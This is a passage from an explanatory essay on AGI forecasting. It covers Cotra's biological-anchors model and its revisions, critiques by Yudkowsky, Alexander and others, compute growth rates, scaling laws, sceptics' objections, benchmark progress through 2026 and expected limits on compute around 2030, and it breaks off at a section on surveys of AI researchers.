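| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
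| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are too low | | 10% |

For comparison, OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason is that a much lower figure would have implied that AI projects finished by 2020 had a good chance of being transformative.

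In her evolution anchor, Cotra treated evolution as an enormous search that eventually found the human brain. She assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time, and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. They assume a neural network that does as much computing as the brain for each second's worth of experience. The training compute is then

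FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples

Cotra took the number of examples from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's size to the data it needs. The middle term, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A next-word prediction can be checked immediately, but it might take months to tell whether a decision about running a company was good, so each example of the latter requires millions of times more computation. Cotra considered horizon length the largest uncertainty in her report.

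She then estimated when developers could afford this much compute. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

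Combining all this gave a 10% chance that training would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### How growth rates set the date

The calculation multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is the cost of the largest training run, and algorithmic efficiency is how many times less compute a given result takes than it did in a base year. The forecast date is the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. With steady growth, the wait in years is

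log(requirement ÷ effective compute today) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Suppose the largest training run at the start of 2026 has an effective compute of 10^28 FLOP and a transformative model needs 10^35, ten million times more. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year and FLOP per dollar grows 1.6-fold, physical compute grows 4-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also grows 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches the requirement after log(10^7) ÷ log(12), or about 6.5 years, in mid-2032. If efficiency instead grows 6-fold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and reaches the requirement in early 2031.

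| Wait in years if algorithmic efficiency grows | 1.3 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 2.5 times a year | 9.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Spending stays flat | 22 | 10.3 | 7.1 |

Going from 3 to 6 saves less than a year and a half when spending is also growing fast, and more than three years when it isn't. The slowest column matters most because its rate, 1.3 times a year, is close to what Cotra assumed.

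### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. She gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in her 2020 forecast) and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she had come to require less of the model. She had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly develop the remaining abilities. If people needed ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, and AI systems made the work ten times faster, it would take one year.

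The lower bar also let her drop the assumption that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person, which might take compute-intensive training on very long tasks. By 2022 she thought the first such models could manage without this ability and that it would come later. But learning unfamiliar skills is the central ability of Carmack's toddler. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from forecasting an easier event, and that part is no reason to expect Carmack's milestone sooner.

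She also corrected her figure for how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low. Her long-run assumptions imply that effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years.

Cotra has since joined METR, and she still finds her forecasts too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that her January 2026 predictions about AI's software engineering ability looked much too conservative within a couple of months.

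### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations that begins with Moravec and his forecast for 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of a resource the brain uses is almost no guide to how much a very different machine will need. Nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Compute is more relevant than electricity, but the amount an AI needs still depends on the technique used to build it, which nobody knew.

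He also thought Cotra's dates were too late. If current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would spend those decades looking for better ones and would probably find some. This argument could be right even if biological comparisons were informative.

One reply is that Cotra was estimating something like an upper limit. Training one huge model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, as Epoch AI noted, and a cleverer approach would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, arguing that if the estimate is an upper limit, 2050 should not be the median. He added that it isn't an upper limit if people's ignorance of how to build AGI means they need far more computing power than biology suggests.

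A better reply is that the calculation works without the biology. An early review posted under Cotra's draft compared it to a climate model, into which people can put their own assumptions. For example, someone who thinks training data is the real constraint can raise the compute requirement and slow its decline. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but replaced her biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute AGI would need. This reply defends the arithmetic but concedes most of Yudkowsky's point, because the compute requirement then depends on the forecaster's judgement.

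### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander checked Cotra's growth rates against measurements by Epoch AI. He found that she had been fairly close on spending and on FLOP per dollar. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which grew by a factor of about 3 a year instead of 1.3. By his figures, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 he attributes to her forecast. That 3.6 is higher than the long-run rate of 2.5, possibly because she expected spending to rise faster before 2025.

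Cotra had acknowledged this weakness in the report, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. The compute needed halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow task with a clear score.

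The choice of study contributed more to the error than her adjustment did. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, going from 1.3 to 1.7 would have closed only about 30% of the gap to 3. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the available gains. Later work found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

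Cotra also entered these rates into her model as fixed numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that this made the results overconfident. Entering a range for algorithmic progress would have raised the probability of early dates.

In the recalculation that Alexander cites, correcting the growth rates alone moves the predicted date for full automation of the economy from around 2040 to late 2034, not to 2030 as he implies. The recalculation comes from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which put Epoch's growth rates into a successor to Cotra's model. Tom Davidson built the successor in 2023 to include the help that AI gives to AI research.

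Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which put them closer to full automation than Davidson had supposed. This assumption cut the compute needed from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP and, together with the new growth rates, gave a date of late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown in spending and for other assumptions, Crox settled on an average of 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035. The 2026 scenario has already failed. Crox says the 2.5% figure is hard to ground in data, yet changing it moved the date by about as much as all of Epoch's measurements did.

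Nobody has been able to check the requirement in the same way. Alexander argues that Cotra's strange anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancelled out. He says her dates would barely have changed if she had used only a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that this should worry us. We should not trust an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth by averaging in the Second Coming and an alien landing, even if the two cancel. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two, since five such errors typically combine to a factor of less than five, but it fails when one guess has no connection to the answer.

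David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, questioned the basis for one of the central assumptions in Cotra's calculation, that AI methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based this figure partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide very little information about the state of AI in 2020, which is what she needed to know.

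The two retrospectives also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Since 2024, developers have gained a lot from test-time compute, which means letting models compute more while answering. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts this in Yudkowsky's favour. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before, so some of the recent progress came from something Cotra's formula leaves out. Alexander considers test-time compute too small a change to count as a new paradigm. A commenter adds that it soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace training.

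It is too early to settle the dispute. A median of 2052 cannot be proved wrong in 2026, and Alexander calls it implausible by comparing it with other people's current forecasts. But effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra expected, which makes the choice of anchor less important because it shortens the time between them. Her short-horizon and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^9. Effective compute would take about 23 years to cross that gap if it grew 2.5 times a year, and a little over eight if it grew 12 times a year and could sustain that rate.

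GPT-5 took roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, training an equivalent model with 2020 methods would take about 10^28 FLOP, which is the median of the lifetime anchor. GPT-5 did not cause change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which mildly supports Cotra's decision to give this anchor a weight of only 5%.

### Chips, spending and algorithms

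Crox gives the growth rates separately, using Epoch's data up to early 2025.

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | about 2.5 times |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times |
| Effective compute | about 12 times |

Training compute should equal spending times FLOP per dollar, but the growth rates in those two rows multiply to only 3.4 to 4 times a year. Longer training runs may explain some of the difference, since developers get more computing from the same chips by using them for more months. Alexander gives a slower growth rate for training compute, 3.6 times a year.

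Growth in algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of these rates because researchers have to infer it by comparing models of different ages, sizes and training data. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, meaning that efficiency multiplies by between 1.8 and 5.3 each year.

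Better chips contribute the least to growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, improvements in FLOP per dollar account for about 12–19% of the growth, spending for about 37% and algorithms for about 44%. Across the whole range of estimates for algorithmic efficiency, the share from chips stays between a tenth and a quarter. Effective compute grows tenfold in about 11 months with all three factors together, but would take five to eight years to do so with better chips alone.

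Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated improvements in chips, which have grown more slowly than spending or algorithms, so even a perfect hardware forecast would have missed most of the growth in effective compute. The faster factors are also harder to extrapolate. Crox expected spending to keep growing at the same pace only until around 2030, when AI companies would each need hundreds of billions of dollars for the next generation of data centres. If spending then stopped growing while chips and algorithms improved as before, growth in effective compute would fall from about 12 times a year to between four and five times a year.

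## Whether deep learning has reached its limits

Growth in effective compute brings AGI closer only while deep learning keeps turning compute into ability. Critics have warned several times since 2022 that it was about to stop doing so. People on both sides often confuse three claims: that prediction errors still shrink as developers scale models up, that models' measured abilities still rise, and that present methods will be enough for AGI. Each claim needs different evidence. Someone can expect errors to shrink and test scores to rise for years and still think the result won't be AGI, which is roughly what many of the best-known sceptics believe.

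### Prediction error and scale

A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Its loss measures how far wrong those predictions are on average. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law to the results. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), gives it as

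loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself. No model can remove it, because even a perfect reader can't be sure how a stranger's sentence will end. The second term is the error that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the error that comes from limited training text.

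The same team trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed GPT-3, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives the following results for these parameter and token counts, and then for ten times as many of each.

| Part of the loss | Chinchilla | Ten times the parameters and text |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of text | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Limited size | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Limited text | 0.16 | 0.09 |
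| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much, or 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to what was used to train GPT-5. The total loss falls by only 6%, but the part that a developer can reduce halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. Chinchilla's loss is equivalent to choosing the next token from 6.9 equally likely options, compared with 6.1 for the larger model and 5.4 for a perfect one.

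Under the formula, adding compute always reduces error. Each hundredfold increase removes about half of the remaining error, but each reduction is smaller than the last and requires a hundred times more compute. At the recent growth rate of training compute, a hundredfold increase takes about three years.

Later work supports using the formula to design models more than using it to predict their loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of text to parameters hardly changes with scale because the two exponents are nearly equal. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to reproduce the fit and found it significantly off. The errors seem to be in the 1.69 and the 0.28, since the other three constants came out much the same. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions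 get worse the further one extrapolates to larger amounts of compute. The second decimal place in the table and the exact height of the floor are therefore not very reliable.

### Why lower error does not tell us which abilities appear

Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. It could fall from 1.94 to 1.81 because the model guesses slightly better everywhere, or because it guesses much better at a few tokens that are hard to work out, such as those in the last line of a calculation. The model has become good at arithmetic only in the second case.

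*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got steadily worse. Small changes also affected whether performance improved with scale. On a test of common-sense questions, one research team's models improved cleanly with scale while another's did not, although the two teams had used some of the same training text. The data came from just two projects, so 39% is not a general rate, but irregular results were easy to find on popular tests.

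Loss still partly indicates a model's abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of text to the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even when their sizes and designs differ. A developer can therefore learn which abilities accompany a given loss once a model has reached it. Predicting those abilities in advance is harder, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it as an open problem, particularly for abilities that are absent in small models and appear suddenly in large ones.

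Sudden jumps in a model's performance can come from steady improvement when a test counts only completed tasks. Suppose that booking a hotel takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the booking. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of bookings. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99%, it completes 82%.

People can overestimate or underestimate what the next model will do. In 2021, a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. The language model Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022.

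### Walls that critics predicted

Early in 2022, Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a language model would never learn, for example, that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He believed that no text anywhere explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not know it. Benjamin Todd writes in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours (March 2025, updated October 2026), that GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently within months, and that GPT-4 answered it easily.

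LeCun was probably right that few people have written the rule down. But many sentences imply it, such as those about drinks spilling when someone bumps a table, and a model can learn the rule from them. He mistakenly assumed that a model could learn only what its training text states outright.

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that larger models were still unreliable and poor at reasoning, and that the field needed to combine them with older methods based on explicit symbols and rules. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than its predecessors at nearly everything, so deep learning had not hit a wall in the sense of scores no longer rising.

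His underlying argument is harder to dismiss. Less than three months after the essay, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, explained that deep learning does well on common situations, for which there is plenty of data, and badly on rare ones. He called it "one tool among many", and offered to bet that in 2029 no single AI system would pass three of these five tests:

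- follow a film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives
- answer questions about a novel reliably, including what the text leaves unsaid
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

The last of these looks much closer than it did in 2022. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model, many of them with computer-checkable proofs. Marcus's prediction that AI will fail the kitchen test still looks safe. Today's best systems also run code and use calculators and proof checkers, which makes them closer to the mixture of tools he recommended than a neural network alone would be.

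The warnings of late 2024 came from inside the industry. According to reports, the newest models were gaining less than expected from larger pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading believer in scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. *Is AI progress slowing down?* argued in response that it was too early to declare scaling dead.

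Both were partly right. Sutskever was right that the next gains would come from something other than pretraining, and the modest increase in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shows that developers did slow its growth. 80,000 Hours attributes the slowdown to developers finding a better use for the money, and notes that pretraining still produced gains. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model scored well above the trend on a combination of tests, and the leading explanation is an unusually large pretraining run.

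### Training models to reason

They came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The developer gives a model a problem, such as a math puzzle, and has it write out its reasoning before answering. A program checks the answer. If the answer is correct, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make that kind of reasoning more likely. The developer repeats this with many more problems. The method hardly worked before 2023 because models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a correct answer, which left little to reinforce.

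On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the subject can mostly answer, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn a successor, GPT-4o, into a model called o1, which scored about 70%, roughly level with the experts. OpenAI announced a better model, o3, three months later.

The method also eased a shortage of training text. A model can attempt 100,000 problems, and the developer can train the next model on only the solutions that pass the check. This works well in mathematics and programming but less well in business strategy, where nobody can check an answer quickly.

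A model that reasons reliably can also benefit from more time to think. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily as it used up to a hundred times more computation on each coding problem. By 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had produced over 100 billion tokens to reach their claimed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. A person thinking at 300 tokens a minute, the pace 80,000 Hours assumes for humans, would need more than 600 years without a break to produce that many.

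Longer reasoning has a drawback that better training lacks, because the customer pays for it again with every answer.

### How far test scores have risen

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The highest score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). It rose by an average of about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch dates the change of pace to around April 2024 and has since measured a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. The speed-up therefore began before the reports of a slowdown, and the index shows no second speed-up in 2026. The index shows how fast models are improving, but it can't show how far they are from AGI because a point on the scale has no everyday meaning.

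Individual tests show larger jumps.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | low single digits, March 2025 | 77%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |

The two ARC tests come from the ARC Prize Foundation, and people can solve every task in both. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which a few coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the controls and the goal.

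Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that let it use OpenAI's own features for managing what information it keeps available during a long game. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies. The gap suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of a long game, and that software around the model could make up for it.

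FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its early and late scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026, which cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections can't account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%, and Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. According to 80,000 Hours, Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was among the optimists, but his date for 97% was about four years too late.

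These results show that measured abilities have kept rising, but they exaggerate how broad the improvement is. Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* that developers now train heavily on the tasks they care about most and can check automatically. Test scores are therefore a weaker guide to a model's untested abilities than they were when nearly all of its skill came from predicting text. For example, a higher score on FrontierMath is good evidence that a model has improved at mathematics, but weak evidence that it has improved at managing a building site.

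### What the sceptics think is missing

Many researchers doubt that present methods are enough for AGI, including most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The best sceptical case is consistent with everything in the previous table. AI may become superhuman at any task with a clear goal and a quick way to check the result, but most jobs consist largely of other things, such as deciding what is worth doing, coordinating with colleagues and knowing how an organisation really works. Reinforcement learning struggles with these because no program can mark the answers, and the training text contains little of this knowledge.

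If so, people will remain the bottleneck. If programming takes up half of a software engineer's week and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long. The engineer then gets through about 1.8 times as much work, and even infinitely fast programming would only double the amount.

LeCun's main objection concerns learning from the physical world. In the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded in 2022, he said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving software had failed to master it after millions of simulated hours. The teenager already has a model of how objects move and knows without trying it that turning the wheel beside a cliff would be fatal. Babies acquire this model mostly by watching. In LeCun's view, machines cannot easily do the same because language models learn by assigning a probability to every possible next token,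 and this method does not carry over to video, where nobody can list every possible next second.

LeCun told the Big Technology Podcast that there was "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI by only scaling up language models. He has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems that learn world models for factories, robots and healthcare. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun's test of intelligence, which is whether a system can solve new problems it wasn't trained to solve. LeCun's objection to relying on scaling doesn't commit him to a late date, and in 2025 he said that human-level AI might be "several years" away.

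François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. By this definition, a high score achieved through extra training data, as could happen with BabyVision, is poor evidence of intelligence.

Richard Sutton, who has called for reworking deep learning, says language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. Like Carmack, he wants systems that keep learning from experience, as animals do.

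People also learn far more efficiently than AI systems. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post from November 2025, compares human players of the strategy game StarCraft II with DeepMind's AlphaStar, which needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play to reach the top league. Even a 35-year-old professional who had played 16 hours a day since birth would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. They also adapt when an opponent tries something new, whereas AlphaStar's skills were fixed. The post concludes that AGI has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving by the end of 2032.

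Andrej Karpathy, who once ran Tesla's self-driving software team, describes progress in reliability as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much again. A demonstration that works nine times out of ten can therefore be years away from becoming a product. In October 2025 he expected useful AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, to take about a decade.

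In April 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as problems still to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Models lose track of information over long tasks, and they can solve a hard mathematical problem and then make an elementary mistake. Yet Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. His list is close to the sceptics' and overlaps with the insights Carmack says are missing, so he disagrees with the sceptics mostly about how long these problems will take to solve.

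### Which objections the 2026 results answer

One of the sceptics' claims has proved false. The November 2025 post asked why, in trillions of tokens of output, there was "not one example" of a language model producing a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a millionfold increase in scale would change this. Less than a year later, AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim, and many now have computer-checked proofs.

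Later evidence has weakened Karpathy's timetable but not his reasoning about reliability. Two months after calling AI agents a decade away, he tried newer ones and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". 80,000 Hours reports that by September 2026 the best models could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more. At an 80% success rate, however, the limit was about three hours. The hotel example helps explain both findings, since each extra nine of reliability may take years to achieve but can make a nearly useless agent useful.

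ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to handle new problems, which Chollet and LeCun demand of AI systems. Its games come without instructions, and the hidden games used for scoring are not in anyone's training data. Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, which makes it hard to argue that deep learning systems can only repeat what they have seen. The claim that they learn inefficiently is easier to defend, because a developer can still prepare a model by training it on thousands of similar games.

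Progress in dealing with the physical world is mixed. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images alone in 50 hours, about as long as a person takes. That requires a model to see, remember and plan over a long period. But the game waits for the player's input, unlike the Atari console in Carmack's laboratory. The leading models of early 2026 were also still failing children's picture puzzles.

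None of these results shows a model that keeps learning after its release. Todd expects that either researchers will achieve continual learning or models will not need it. Researchers are working on it directly, and he reckons that the field has found a new source of progress every one or two years. Models may not need it if they can keep enough notes and take in enough text at once. Such a model would have a complete record of its work but would never get better at it. That might be enough for the minimal definition of AGI, and perhaps for much paid work, but it would not satisfy Sutton or count as Carmack's toddler.

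The record of failed predictions should make people cautious about saying what deep learning can't do, but some of the remaining objections may still prove right. Critics were wrong mainly about abilities that developers could train with more text or automatic checking, and the remaining objections mostly concern abilities for which neither is available.

### Why growth may slow around 2030

Even if present methods could reach AGI with enough compute, developers may not be able to keep increasing compute at the current rate. Todd argues in his 80,000 Hours essay that they can sustain this rate until at least 2028, but that several limits will start to slow them around 2030.

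Money is the most flexible of these constraints. A training run with a thousand times the compute of GPT-4 would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies can afford. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions, which AI companies could pay only if their revenue kept growing. Todd estimates that the leading models bring in about $100 billion a year and that this revenue is more than tripling annually, which would bring it to $10 trillion in about four years. But revenue can grow like that only if AI takes over a large part of the world's office work, so paying for the further hundredfold increase depends on AI already being close to AGI.

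Chip production is harder to expand. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. AI's share of TSMC's most advanced production has risen to about half, so after one more doubling, AI chip output can grow only as fast as the company builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Todd estimates that these constraints might limit growth in world chip production to 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, total computing power would then grow about 1.5-fold annually, compared with three- to fivefold recently.

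Limited electricity could also slow AI progress. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use 40%. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it, but power stations take years to build.

The supply of researchers is also finite. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. If it continued to grow tenfold every four years, it would employ nearly a million people by 2035. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Less compute for experiments would slow them further.

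Todd concludes that progress that now takes two years might take three to five once compute slows, and five to seven if research slows as well. The growth formula used for Cotra's forecast gives similar answers. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency still grows threefold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead of 12-fold, and what now takes two years would take 3.3. If growth in algorithmic efficiency also slows to 1.7-fold a year, the same progress would take about 5.2 years.

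Carmack's odds imply roughly the same chance of success every year, whereas Todd argues that the yearly chance is highest in the next few years, while inputs are growing fastest, and drops after about 2030 unless AI has begun to do the research itself. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has already doubled in pace, which suggests that AI could begin doing so by then. Todd gives a 40% chance of transformative AI within the next few years, 30% for a somewhat later arrival before 2036, and 30% for everything else, though he says these figures can shift by 25 percentage points from day to day.

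The argument is about when AGI is most likely to arrive. It can't by itself show that AGI is likely by 2030, because that depends on how much more effective compute AGI needs. The table shows how long the wait from today would be if effective compute keeps growing 12-fold a year, or if it does so for four years and then slows.

| Effective compute needed, relative to today | No slowdown | Slows to 4.5-fold a year | Slows to 2.6-fold a year |
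|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand times | 3.7 years | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 1 million times | 5.6 years | 6.6 years | 8.1 years |
| 1 billion times | 8.3 years | 11.2 years | 15.3 years |

A slowdown in compute growth would delay AGI by several years if AGI is far off, but would make no difference if it is close. A forecaster who expects the 2030 limits to delay AGI by decades has to assume either that AGI requires a very large amount of compute or that it faces an obstacle more compute can't overcome.

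Vladimir Nesov makes the second kind of assumption in an essay read aloud on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular). He expects training compute to grow three or four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that an advance like the one in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. He also expects natural text to run out at about the same time, and suspects that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that models already have from pretraining. If he is right about reinforcement learning, AGI might take decades. The mathematical results of 2026 are some evidence against his view of it, since a model probably could not have absorbed solutions to open problems from text. But pretraining could still have supplied most of the skills needed to solve them.

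### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner because he thinks reinforcement learning is a poor replacement for pretraining. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he concluded that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning, and that the improvement at a fixed answer length is too small to drive AI progress.

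*How well does reinforcement learning scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare the gains from letting a model reason longer with the gains from more reinforcement learning. To match the gain from reasoning 100 times longer, a developer typically has to increase the compute for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold. Such increases were possible at first because developers started from almost nothing. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spent only about $1 million on computing for the reinforcement learning of its R1 model, released in January 2025. According to Todd, reinforcement learning now accounts for most training compute, so it can now grow only as fast as training budgets do.

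In February 2026, in *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord*, Ord thought reinforcement learning could be scaled up about tenfold before it caught up with pretraining, and another tenfold after that. By his ratio, this hundredfold increase would improve a model as much as letting it reason ten times longer. He therefore predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and only a little in 2026. The rapid gains of 2026 are larger than most readers would expect from his account, but they don't refute his forecast.

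The November 2025 post used another of Ord's calculations to argue that the method had already reached its limit. By that calculation, scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity that the world generates in a year. The calculation assumes that chips and algorithms stay at their present efficiency, but a reply to Ord, *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, points out that both are improving. Effective compute would grow more slowly, but those improvements alone would still multiply it by about four each year.

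Ord's forecast will also be hard to check with the usual tests. He expects scores to keep rising for a while because developers can pay for longer reasoning, and most tests don't measure what an answer costs. A fairer check would compare what successive models can do for the same price.

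## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys are the best evidence of what the field as a whole expects. They collect forecasts from hundreds or thousands of researchers, but usually not their reasons, so readers cannot check the reasoning step by step as they can with Cotra, Todd and Ord. Surveys that ask the same question in different ways can also show how firmly researchers hold their views.

### Four surveys by AI Impacts

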